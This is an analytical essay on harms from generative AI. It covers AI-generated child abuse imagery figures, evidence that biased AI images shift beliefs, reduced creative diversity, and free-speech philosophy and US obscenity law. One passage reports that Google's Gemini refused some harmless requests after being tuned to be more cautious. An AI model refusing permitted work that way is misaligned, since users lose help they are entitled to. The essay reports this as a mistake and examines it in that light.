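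The IWF's numbers have risen less steadily than the coverage suggests. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) compares the 6,310 images from the first half of 2026 with 4,512 in all of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images. The IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that year, 14 per cent more than in 2024. The IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) reports that 3,440 of the 2025 items were videos, up 26,362 per cent, which implies only 13 videos in 2024. If the two yearly totals cover the same kinds of material, still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Offenders may have moved to video, or analysts may have looked in different places.

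### Which routes lead back to a particular child

An altered picture of a real child has an identifiable victim, so legislators can justify banning it without any theory about demand. That justification would hold even if synthetic material were a perfect substitute for real recordings.

The abuse pictures in training data also show particular children, some of whom police have identified. Yet one picture among billions has an imperceptible effect on any image the model later produces, so a victim can't trace an output to her own picture. Her strongest complaint is that the developer copied and used a record of her abuse, and this would hold even if the model never produced anything sexual. When offenders build a model around one child's likeness, the harm is as direct as when they alter a picture of that child.

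The burden on investigators is diffuse, and so is any stimulation. Nobody has shown whether stimulation outweighs substitution.

Amazon already puts an invisible watermark on every image its own models generate, partly because such marks can help police tell synthetic images from images of real victims. If a developer marked each output so that police software recognized it at once, removed every abuse image from its training data and blocked any use of a real child's picture, a request for a sexual image of an invented minor would use no child's picture and take investigators very little time. To justify refusing the request by its effects, the developer would have to rely on normalization or on a guess that M × g is larger than N × d. Otherwise it would have to argue that the depiction is wrong in itself.

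Few offenders would choose a model that marks its images and was trained without real abuse material when they can run models without those safeguards on their own computers. A legislator who expects most synthetic images to be unmarked, and to come from models possibly trained on real abuse, has a reason to ban them all, whatever their effect on demand. That reason would be weaker if police could reliably tell which images came from a model with the safeguards.

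## Cultural effects of one model's output at scale

The harms discussed so far end in abuse or injury to somebody, even if nobody can say who. Some critics of generative AI also worry about effects that involve no crime. Millions of people now get pictures and prose from the same few models. If the output of those models is skewed, it may change how people see each other and make their writing more alike.

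### Representational harm

Representational harm is the harm a portrayal does to a social group, for example by reinforcing a stereotype. Researchers contrast it with allocative harm, in which a system affects who gets something of value, such as a job or a loan. If a company's software marks down applications from women, an investigator can count the women who missed interviews and compare them with similar men, but no one can make a similar count for one more picture of a female nurse.

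Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to define representational harm more precisely. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed, distinguishes between the words people say, what they do by saying them, and what happens as a result. For example, a guest who remarks that the room is cold may be asking the host to close the window, and the host may then close it or take offence.

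Corvi and colleagues apply this to text from language models, without assuming that a model intends anything. A sentence claiming that all members of a group share some trait is an act of stereotyping. The representational harm is the effect of that act, which is to entrench a hierarchy in which some groups have more power, status or opportunity than others. They also define acts of demeaning and erasing a group, such as denying that bisexual people exist. Flattery can qualify too, since praising a group for its bravery may reduce its members to that one trait. An allocative harm, by contrast, puts the hierarchy into practice by leaving somebody with less.

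Corvi and colleagues can separate what a model produced, which a researcher can check by reading it, from its effects on people, which need other research. But they hold that an output entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the model produces it, and they list changes in people's beliefs as a further effect that may come at once or later. This makes entrenchment itself hard to test. A sceptic can agree that a sentence expresses a stereotype and still doubt that one more copy of it makes any difference.

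### Do biased outputs change beliefs?

The best-known evidence concerns a search engine. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 Americans each searched Google for pictures of occupations, written descriptions of occupations, or, in the control group, unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 to 1. People who had searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint than either of the other groups, which would be a shift of three percentage points if the ends of the scale stood for "all women" and "all men".

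The picture group also scored higher than the control group on an implicit bias test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the arts. The difference was still there three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results only suggestive, partly because researchers dispute how reliable the test is.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a comparable experiment with AI images. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed White men, although only 44 per cent of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Before and after viewing a set of images, 100 participants repeatedly looked at six real faces and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Among those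 who viewed the AI pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, the share of choices that were White men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. Among the controls, who viewed abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent.

The two groups moved apart by about seven points, or nearly half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). Because the sample was so small, the true difference could be anywhere from one to thirteen points. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the difference lasted.

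*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four studies in which participants looked at six AI pictures, either varied or uniform, and then estimated a percentage, such as the share of American accountants who are men. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw varied pictures gave lower estimates in all four studies, and those who saw uniform pictures gave higher estimates in three. It made no difference whether participants thought an AI or an artist had made the pictures, so a label saying "AI-generated" may not prevent the effect.

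The comparison was with people who had seen no pictures, not with the true percentages, so a lower estimate was not necessarily more accurate. Participants may also have been reasoning sensibly. Someone who knows little about accountants and sees pictures of six, all men, has some reason to raise his estimate of the share who are men, though he is mistaken to treat the pictures as a fair sample.

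In four experiments reported in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose words to describe their characters, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. Stereotyped advice strengthened the stereotypes in their choices. Advice that went against the stereotypes reversed them, though people followed it less readily. Participants had the advice in front of them while they chose, so the experiments show that people follow biased advice but not that they keep believing it.

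Readers also reject some of what they see. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), participants who did not know the source of a set of statements about gender agreed more with the unbiased statements than with the biased ones.

One study comes close to showing a measurable loss. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 image generators. Faces from 23 of them could be compared with photographs of real people, and human raters found the generated faces more attractive in all 23 cases. In a separate experiment, 570 Americans assessed applicants for a customer service job. Those who first saw applications with AI-generated faces put 72.5 per cent of the later, real candidates through to an interview, compared with 77.4 per cent among people who had seen only real faces. Both groups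 assessed the same real candidates with the same qualifications.

About five in every 100 candidates therefore lost an interview because of AI-generated faces, though nobody could identify which five. The effect may be smaller in practice, because Alvero and colleagues chose especially attractive AI faces and tested a single session. Participants in these experiments did not see a model's output for months, as regular users do, so the effects could fade within a week or build up over years.

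### Better stories that are more alike

A model can also narrow what people create without portraying anyone badly. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote unaided, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could get five ideas scored about 8 per cent higher than unaided ones for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop them. The least creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But the stories written with AI help were more similar to each other than the unaided ones were, according to a software comparison of the texts.

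Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept help that made the collection less varied. The study's design probably exaggerates the loss of variety, because the writers could not tell GPT-4 what they wanted. Everyone writing on a topic drew on answers to the same request, whereas ordinary users write their own requests.

Later studies mostly point the same way. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments, including one that asked people to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Ninety-four per cent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine people gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Switching to another company's model may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about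 time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

Uniformity can also favour one culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 Indians and Americans write short pieces, some with automatic suggestions. The suggestions, such as pizza for a favourite food and Christmas for a favourite festival, made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'.

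Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. More than 800 people from over 40 countries thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples, some of them from ChatGPT. Each person's answers became examples for later participants. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the collection grew more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative. These participants had to produce something different from the examples, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers could build a story on the idea they received. How a tool presents its suggestions may matter as much as which model it uses.

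If AI help also leads many more people to write stories, the whole collection could become more varied even though any two stories in it are more alike.

### Why the harm lies in the distribution

Suppose a quarter of surgeons are women, but a model draws a woman only 3 per cent of the time when asked for a surgeon. One picture of a man wrongs nobody in particular, since an accurate model would also draw a man three times out of four. An accurate model would draw ten men in a row about once in 18 attempts, and a thousand in a row practically never. The developer can therefore find the pattern by generating a thousand pictures.

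This harm lies in the distribution, meaning the proportions among all the outputs a model produces for a type of request. Corvi and colleagues judge outputs one at a time and leave distributions to later work, so their definitions do not capture it. Kernohan's argument about accumulated contempt has a similar structure, but each joke in his example is at least slightly contemptuous, whereas nothing is wrong with the picture of the surgeon.

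AlDahoul and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion to generate 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions. In 16 of the professions, including doctor and professor, 90 per cent of the pictures showed men. When the request mentioned only "a person", 65 per cent of the pictures showed men, although men and women appeared equally often in a sample of the training images. Some of the skew must therefore have come from something other than the balance of the training data.

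Refusing individual requests does not correct a skewed distribution. If the developer refused every request for a surgeon, users would lose the few pictures of women too. If it discarded pictures of men until women made up a quarter of the rest, it would throw away 88 of every 100 pictures, none of them objectionable on its own. It can instead change what the model draws when the user has not specified a gender. AlDahoul and colleagues did this by training 12 versions of the model, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and choosing a version at random for each picture, which made the split between men and women almost even.

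Changing the default also seems to work better than warning people. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults. Participants made fewer stereotyped choices when the AI offered fewer stereotyped pictures, but being aware of the problem did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

A developer has to keep measuring, because results from one model or one kind of request may not hold for others. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, analysed 1,344 images from three generators and found that the bias varied with the request and the platform. Automated measurements can also mislead. Alvero and colleagues used software that scored faces from successive versions of Midjourney as increasingly close to ordinary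 photographs in attractiveness, but human raters thought the gap had grown.

### Gemini's false diversity

In February 2024, a correction of this kind went wrong in Google's chatbot, Gemini, which had just gained image generation. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and others got similarly inaccurate pictures of the American founders. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, and it began to restore the feature in late August.

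Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may want to see more than one ethnicity. But Google had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

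*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter et al., 2025) cites Google's pictures of racially mixed German soldiers as an example of a careless correction that does harm of its own. Google wanted a better distribution across its pictures, but the correction changed individual pictures, which can be false. The distribution was wrong too, since German soldiers in 1943 were almost entirely White. The false pictures may even have done representational harm. Corvi and colleagues count an output as erasure when it makes a hierarchy look simpler than it is, and a racially mixed Nazi army hides whom the Nazis excluded and murdered.

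Gemini's mistake of drawing a Black Nazi soldier was much easier to notice than the skew Google had set out to correct. One screenshot could prove the mistake, whereas it takes many pictures to prove that a model rarely draws female surgeons. A company that relies on public complaints will therefore hear more about overcorrection than about the original problem.

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) distinguishes characteristics that should make no difference to how a system treats people from those that can justify a difference. If we extend the distinction to pictures, race should make no difference when someone asks for a person walking a dog, but it matters a great deal when they ask for a soldier in Hitler's army. Sometimes the request does not make clear whether race should matter. The musical *Hamilton* casts Black and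 Latino actors as the American founders, and a theatre director planning a similar production might want the same kind of picture that embarrassed Google.

### Who chooses the baseline?

Calling a distribution skewed requires choosing what it should be. Glickman and Sharot's figures for financial managers show how much the judgment depends on that choice.

| Baseline | Financial managers it would show | Main difficulty |
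|---|---|---|
| Whatever the model produces | 85% White men | The model may add a skew of its own |
| The current workforce | 44% men in the US, about half in the UK | It differs between countries, and some workforces reflect past discrimination |
| Equal numbers | Half men, half women | It misrepresents jobs that one gender dominates |

Asking users what they prefer does not settle which images a model should produce. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues ran three studies in which 1,881 people used a simulated image generator. In one, most participants preferred pictures that matched the real proportions of men and women or were more balanced. Those two preferences conflict for nurses, since most nurses are women.

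Kiden and colleagues argue that people from a culture should judge how models depict it, because image generators tend to reflect Western norms. They developed a method with 59 people from 19 countries, but found disagreements within communities as well as between them. Truong and colleagues add that many measures of fairness are incompatible with each other, and that researchers usually choose among them case by case. A developer's promise to remove bias is therefore unclear unless it specifies which measure it will use.

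Critics also ask why a private firm should steer culture at all. Nobody elected Google to decide what a typical person looks like, and its choice reaches far more people than any one magazine editor's. The experiments strengthen this objection, because if pictures of six men raise people's estimates of how many accountants are men, an evenly mixed set could make people underestimate how many men work in a job that men dominate. A firm could use the same influence to distort people's beliefs, and its next owner may want to push them the other way. There is also little evidence of lasting harm, which makes it harder to justify steering people who have not asked for it.

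The best reply is that a firm cannot avoid choosing, because a request for a picture of a surgeon does not say what the surgeon looks like and the picture has to show somebody. Leaving the model unadjusted would mean accepting its skew, which may match neither the world nor the training data. This justifies having a default, but not keeping it secret. A firm could publish its target and the proportions its model produces, so that outsiders could check both, and let users change the default. It could also choose not to apply the default to requests about particular historical events.

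Competition would reduce any one firm's influence if models had different defaults, but the river and weaver metaphors suggest that models from different companies can be very similar. User settings are also limited, because they let an advertiser choose how varied the people in its pictures are but give no choice to the people who see the advertisement.

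## Free expression and harm that depends on other people's choices

Many of the harms that critics attribute to images of invented people depend on what a viewer later chooses to do. Arguments about such harms usually start from the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). The principle allows coercion only to prevent harm to others, so neither a person's own good nor other people's disapproval is enough to justify it.

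Speech fits this principle badly. A novel about a charming burglar may tempt a reader to try burglary, and a history of a war may move someone to avenge it. Nearly everything people publish has some chance of leading to serious harm. A state could ban almost any book if any chance of harm were enough to justify a ban. But it couldn't punish a man for urging a mob to attack his neighbour if speakers were never responsible for what their listeners do.

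Mill would let a newspaper print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but would let the state punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the newspaper article could still do harm, but that where people have time to argue back, the benefits of open argument justify that harm. This reasoning is hard to apply to a chatbot. Normalization takes months or years, so there is plenty of time for a reply, but if only one person ever sees an image or a story, nobody else knows there is anything to reply to.

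### Scanlon's argument from autonomy

T. M. Scanlon, whose contractualism came up earlier, proposed a firmer limit in a 1972 paper. *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) sets out the argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. A state may have only those powers that citizens could accept while still regarding themselves as autonomous, rational people.
2. People who regard themselves in this way must think it is up to them what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting.
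3. They know they will make mistakes and will never have all the information they need. Even so, they could not let the state protect them from false beliefs by controlling what they hear.
4. Nor could they let the state silence a speaker because listeners might find the case for some harmful act convincing. The state can forbid the act and punish anyone who commits it, but each listener has to judge the reasons.
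5. So a state that wants to restrict speech may not count, as part of its justification, the false beliefs that listeners form or the harm they do because the speech convinced them it was worth doing.

Scanlon called this conclusion the Millian principle. It holds even when the harm is real and foreseeable, so a government might know that a pamphlet will lead to three murders and still have no right to ban it for that reason. The government may still regulate how people express themselves, for example by stopping them from blocking traffic. It may also punish someone who publishes a recipe for nerve gas, because a recipe gives people the means to kill rather than a reason to.

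The table applies the principle to the grounds for restriction that have come up so far.

| Ground for restriction | What the viewer does | Does the principle exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The material persuades people that abuse is acceptable | Judges that the act is worth doing | Yes |
| It makes the conduct seem more common than it is | Forms a false belief | Yes |
| It makes people want recordings of real abuse | Acquires a desire | Disputed |
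| It teaches a method | Uses the information | No |
| It takes up investigators' time | Nothing | No |
| It alters a picture of a real child | Nothing | No |

Someone who accepts Scanlon's argument could therefore support a ban on synthetic images that police can't tell from photographs, but not on the ground that the images change viewers' minds.

### Scanlon's second thoughts

Scanlon abandoned most of this argument within a decade. The principle seems to rule out laws against deceptive advertising, because false advertisements do harm by being believed. It also makes it hard to defend a ban on televised cigarette advertisements, which may persuade people to smoke without deceiving them. Similarly, if someone faked a recording of a politician discussing electoral fraud, the politician could complain about the damage to her reputation, but the principle would forbid a state to count the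 harm to voters who believed the recording.

Scanlon also later asked why people should bear unlimited harm merely because it results from persuasion. Robert Amdur made a related objection in 1980, arguing that autonomous people want to hear all sides of an argument but also want to avoid being murdered by someone a speaker has incited.

Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, calls his earlier appeal to autonomy a mistake and "implausibly broad". He complains that people use "autonomy" for several different things, including being well placed to make up your own mind and being responsible for your beliefs in a way that bars others from restricting speech to improve them. He still accepts the 1972 principle for discussion of how we should govern ourselves, because people have a strong interest in making up their own minds about politics and a government with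 the power to correct them would plainly threaten that interest. For other kinds of speech, he would ask whether a particular rule threatens the interests of speakers, audiences or anyone else. A ban on false advertising, for example, may help the audience.

One of these interests is having a say in how a society's customs change. Scanlon imagines a state that bans the film *Brokeback Mountain* because it shows homosexuality in a favourable light. He thinks the ban would be wrong, and not only because gay rights are a possible subject for legislation. The lawmakers could say, perhaps correctly, that the film normalizes homosexuality. But people often use "normalize" for changes in customs that they oppose, so showing that something normalizes a practice is not by itself a reason to restrict it.

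Child abuse, unlike gay relationships, has victims. But a government that relies on this difference has to show that the depictions lead to abuse, or at least that the risk is serious enough to act on. Scanlon's later approach therefore requires estimates of p, which would have been irrelevant under his 1972 principle.

Godfrey-Smith keeps the original argument's idea that making up one's mind has a special status, but drops the ambitious theory of rational agency behind it. He admits that this makes it difficult to avoid weighing free expression against harm. He would still resist doing so case by case, partly because he doesn't trust the people who would do the weighing.

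Godfrey-Smith also suggests that commercial products might have less protection than other expression. Most pornography is a commercial product, so this would allow special rules to reduce the harm it does. Some audience members at Berkeley objected that scholarly books are also sold, and he isn't sure how to answer them. Applied to AI, his suggestion would permit stricter rules for an image generator sold by subscription than for a free model that someone runs on their own computer. Offenders have more reason to use the free model, and he already counts harmful non-commercial pornography as a problem for his view.

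### Influence that bypasses reasons

Scanlon's 1972 argument protects persuasion, so supporters of restrictions can reply that pornography doesn't persuade anybody. Weinstein (2007), in *Democracy, Sex and the First Amendment*, quotes Cass Sunstein's argument that pornography communicates its message indirectly and "bypasses the process of public consideration and debate". It isn't clear how someone could answer a pornographic film, as a reader can answer an editorial by writing to the newspaper.

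The legal scholar Frederick Schauer reached a similar conclusion by imagining a man who pays two prostitutes to have sex in front of him. Schauer thinks a law against this would not restrict speech, and he sees no reason why it should matter if the man watches the same acts on film. Weinstein finds the comparison powerful but incomplete, because films and websites reach large audiences and so can change public attitudes to sex and to women in a way that a private performance can't.

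Koppelman (2007), in *Free Speech and Pornography*, replies that sexual attitudes usually change without much argument. He quotes Scanlon's 1979 remark that earnest treatises on sexual freedom reliably have no effect, whereas people may change their minds when they discover that something that used to offend them excites them. According to Koppelman, pornography produced only for profit played a significant part in the rise of the gay rights movement. He also mentions that performances of Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony in Stalin's Russia normally reversed the last two movements, so that it ended in triumph instead of despair. Most people would call this censorship, even though a symphony contains no argument.

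If speech lost its protection whenever it influenced people without giving them reasons, much fiction and nearly all music would lose it. A better objection would cover only influences that people can't correct for even when they know about them. Koppelman himself takes reasoning to mean deciding what is worth wanting, with full awareness of what one is doing. Experiments on stereotyped AI pictures suggest that awareness doesn't always protect people, but researchers have no comparable evidence for sexual material. To support the objection there, they would have to show that the material changes the conduct of viewers who have thought about it and disapprove of what it depicts.

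Even then, the objection could justify too much censorship. Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, argues that a government may increase people's autonomy by keeping misleading speech from them. Koppelman answers that any censor could say this about any opinion, since the censor will always think that people who accept it have been misled.

### A listener without a speaker

Scanlon's 1972 argument for free expression was about audiences, so it can apply to a ban on a language model's output even though the model may have no opinions to express. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a ban on Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead, so the people with the strongest complaint are the living adults who want to read it. Some theorists go further and hold that a state would threaten free speech even by banning sunsets or video games, if it did so because it disapproved of the thoughts they might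 prompt. On this view, speech needs no author to be protected, and banning AI-written stories because of what readers might come to believe is as objectionable as banning human-written ones for the same reason.

The person who types the request is also partly an author. Many writers think free expression covers diaries, which nobody else need read, and using a model to draft scenes for oneself is similar. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin bases free speech on the needs of thinkers, who often have to say or write an idea before they can examine it. Her theory protects what a user writes to a chatbot more clearly than what the chatbot writes back, because it values speech mainly for letting people know each other's minds through sincere communication, and there may be no mind behind the chatbot's reply.

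Fiction needs a somewhat different defence. Godfrey-Smith says his argument, which concerns how people form beliefs, is largely separate from the case for artistic freedom. A reader who wants a story told by a murderer may want to imagine being someone else, or just to be frightened, and usually isn't trying to decide whether murder is a good idea. Scanlon's later list of interests covers fiction better, because it includes communicating about art, sex and personal life as well as politics.

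Arguments from democracy are weaker for AI output that only one person sees. Weinstein's reply to Schauer was that films reach the public. An image that someone requests for himself and then deletes is closer to Schauer's private performance, and contributes about as little to public debate. For the same reason, it does little to change what the public thinks is normal. A state seeking to ban such an image could not easily argue both that it is too private to deserve protection and that it is corrupting the culture.

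Scanlon's principle also applies only to governments. When a company's model declines to write a story, the user can go elsewhere, and nobody has threatened or punished him. Godfrey-Smith would extend the idea to institutional rules and social norms, but he understands interference mainly as coercion, and a refusal is at most a borderline case. A company's refusal becomes more like a ban if a few companies supply nearly everyone and all refuse the same things.

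### Depictions that are wrong in themselves

Some critics say that certain depictions are wrong because of what they do to people directly, whether or not any viewer later acts on them. The philosopher Rae Langton made an influential argument of this kind in 1993, drawing on speech act theory. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa declared that black people could not vote, the declaration itself took away their vote, as well as leading others to treat them as inferior. Langton argued that pornography can subordinate women in a similar way, by ranking them as inferior, making discrimination against them seem legitimate and depriving them of powers they ought to have.

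The main objection is that a pornographer lacks the legislator's authority. When a tennis umpire calls a ball out, it is out, but a spectator who shouts the same word only expresses an opinion. Langton answered that pornographers may have authority for a particular audience, such as boys who learn about sex from their films. Whether they do depends on how viewers treat the films, so her argument needs evidence too, though of a different kind from crime statistics. She also defended Catharine MacKinnon's claim that pornography silences women, arguing that it can leave a man unable to recognize a woman's "no" as a refusal. Godfrey-Smith agrees with critics that this requires the man to misunderstand her, not just ignore her, and that this is a very demanding condition.

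Langton's argument applies better to some AI output than to others. A chatbot that people consult as an expert on medicine or law may have some of the authority she has in mind, so a demeaning claim in its answer could do more harm than the same claim in a film. The argument is weaker for a picture that a man orders for himself, because the picture has only as much authority as he gives it.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, begins *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) with a man and his two young children who come across a sign attacking Muslims while out walking. Waldron thinks everyone in a decent society needs assurance that they can go to work, to a shop or to school without fear of exclusion. Such signs attack that assurance and let bigots know that others agree with them. On this account, the family has already lost something, even if nobody who reads the sign ever mistreats them.

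Ronald Dworkin replied that hate speech laws undermine the laws that protect minorities. He argued that a democracy can fairly enforce a discrimination ban against its opponents only if it has first let them speak against the ban. Waldron answers that they can usually make their case in more moderate terms. Other critics doubt that officials would apply hate speech laws carefully, because words like "hatred" give them wide discretion. Matthew Kramer objects that a state that has taught its citizens to respect each other can treat bigots with contempt and does not need to silence them.

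Waldron's argument concerns what people see in public, so it gives little reason to refuse a racist joke that one user will read alone. It gives a much stronger reason to refuse someone who uses a model to post thousands of hostile messages under invented names. The people they target can't tell whether the messages come from one person or from many, and their assurance may suffer either way.

Legal moralism is the view that the state may punish an act simply because it is immoral. The best-known dispute about it began in 1957, when a British government committee recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting men. In a 1959 lecture, the judge Patrick Devlin objected that a shared morality holds a society together, so society may use the law to defend that morality just as it uses the law to suppress treason. His test was whether ordinary people, such as jurors, felt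 real indignation and disgust.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that societies fall apart when their sexual morals change. He compared the idea to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. If Devlin meant instead that a society simply is its moral code, any change in morals would destroy it, which is absurd.

Devlin argues that immoral acts together weaken society, which is a diffuse harm. A stricter moralist would say that some acts deserve punishment even if they do not weaken society. Hart rejected this view because punishment makes people suffer and so needs a better justification than other people's disapproval. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *What justifies legislating against pornography?* gives the usual liberal objection, that a state should not ban something merely because people believe it is morally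 undesirable. Koppelman says that if a state bans a picture only because it is wrong to find it arousing, the state is trying to control thought.

A moralist who wants to ban sexual depictions of invented minors has a stronger case than Devlin had, because child abuse is wrong by almost anyone's standards, for reasons that don't depend on custom. But those reasons concern what happens to the child, and these depictions involve no real child. The moralist has to explain why the wrongness of the act makes depicting it wrong, when almost nobody thinks this about murder.

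### The gamer's dilemma

The philosopher Morgan Luck posed the gamer's dilemma in 2009. Many people play video games in which they murder characters, and defend this by saying that nobody really dies. The same defence seems to cover a game in which the player abuses a child character, because no child is really abused, yet most people think playing such a game would be wrong. Unless there is a morally relevant difference between the two kinds of game, we have to condemn many popular games or accept one that almost everyone finds abhorrent.

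Researchers have measured only one effect, a small one from violent games, so people's reactions to the two games would be closer together if they followed evidence of harm. People may be guessing that sexual depictions have a larger effect, and they might be right. Luck considered this answer among others, but it makes the wrongness of the second game depend on a fact that nobody knows. Most people who condemn that game would probably still condemn it if a good study found no effect.

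Motive doesn't seem to explain why the two acts are judged differently either. Players usually kill characters to win, and it is hard to think of a similar reason for the other act. But a designer could make that act necessary for finishing a level, and the game would hardly be acceptable. Some players also kill bystanders for fun, and few people think that is as bad. The second game singles out children as a group, but this doesn't explain much, because a game about murdering children would do that too.

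Christopher Bartel argued that the second game would itself be child pornography, and that such material harms women because it makes inequality sexually attractive. On this view the game has real victims, but the argument depends on a disputed claim about the culture and doesn't apply to a game that leaves the act off screen. Stephanie Patridge argued instead that some images have a social meaning so closely tied to real oppression that a player who says "it's only a game" shows a failure to understand what other people have suffered. Her account explains why a game about lynching would offend people more than one about bank robbers. However, social meanings vary from place to place, and in 1959 her account might have been used to condemn a sympathetic film about gay men.

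Montefiore and Formosa (2022), in *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma*, separate such attempts to find a moral difference from attempts to undermine the intuitions. They question whether the reactions behind the dilemma are moral judgements. If the second game mainly makes people intensely uncomfortable, a moral theory may have nothing to explain. That would be a problem for Devlin, whose test treated disgust as a guide to what the law should forbid.

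Thomas Coghlan and Damian Cox proposed that the important emotion is self-repugnance. A player who shoots a character can usually shrug it off, but one who abused a child character would have reason to be appalled at what he was willing to do for entertainment. Coghlan connects this to integrity in *Integrity and the Gamer's Dilemma* (2025). *The repugnant resolution* (2024) argues that the proposal doesn't resolve the gamer's dilemma. One difficulty is that self-repugnance seems to need a reason. If the player ought to be appalled by one act and not the other, there must already be some difference between them.

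The puzzle extends beyond games. Luck has since argued that it is one case of a wider paradox about treating wrongdoing lightly. *Crossing the Fictional Line* (Montefiore and Formosa, 2023) discusses this wider paradox as "fictionally going too far". In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman applied a version of the puzzle to AI-generated material, calling it the pervert's dilemma. Most people think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone, even if nobody else will ever see it, but not wrong to have a sexual fantasy about them, although neither seems to affect them. Öhman answers that a deepfake looks harmless only when we consider it alone, and that deepfakes as a whole help to keep women in an inferior position. As with other accumulative harms, he must then explain why one man should be held responsible for a total that he barely changes.

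The most promising difference between violent games and fictional sexual depictions of minors, though not a decisive one, is that sexual arousal is real even when its object is imaginary. A player who shoots a character seldom wants anybody dead, whereas someone who seeks out sexual depictions of minors for pleasure is actually aroused by the idea of abuse. Reactions to other cases fit this explanation. Most people accept a serious novel about the abuse of a child, and many would be disturbed by someone who watched fictional murders for sexual pleasure. They seem to object more to taking sexual pleasure in abuse or killing than to depicting it.

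This explanation makes the intuition hard to turn into a rule. If the wrong lies in what a person enjoys, a state that punishes it is punishing a desire, which is what Koppelman objects to. The enjoyment is also very hard to detect. A survivor writing a novel about her childhood and a man who wants the scene for his own pleasure might send a model almost the same request, and the model would have only their words to tell them apart.

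## United States law on depictions without a real victim

Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, the government usually can't punish people for speech because of its content, but courts recognize two exceptions. First, a few categories of speech, including obscenity and recordings of real child sexual abuse, are unprotected, so a state can ban them without proving that any particular item does harm. Second, the government can restrict other speech if it passes strict scrutiny, which means showing that the ban serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Diffuse harms are hard to prove to that standard, so legislators who want to ban sexual images of invented minors have tried to fit them into one of the unprotected categories.

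### Obscenity and the home

The Supreme Court set the current test for obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973), the case of a man who had mailed out unsolicited advertisements for adult books. Material is obscene if it meets three conditions:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex.
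2. It shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Jurors apply local standards to the first two conditions but not to the third, so a serious novel keeps its protection even if one town dislikes it. Judges can also overrule a jury. In 1974 the Supreme Court overturned a Georgia cinema manager's conviction for showing the Hollywood film *Carnal Knowledge*, holding that the film was not obscene.

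None of the *Miller* conditions concerns harm. In *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, decided on the same day as *Miller*, the Court explained why a state doesn't have to prove harm. Georgia wanted to stop two Atlanta cinemas from showing obscene films to consenting adults. The Court acknowledged that there was no conclusive proof linking obscenity to antisocial behaviour, but held that legislators "could quite reasonably determine that such a connection does or might exist". It also held that they could protect the quality of life and the tone of city centres. These are diffuse harms, and Georgia could act on them without good evidence only because obscenity was already unprotected.

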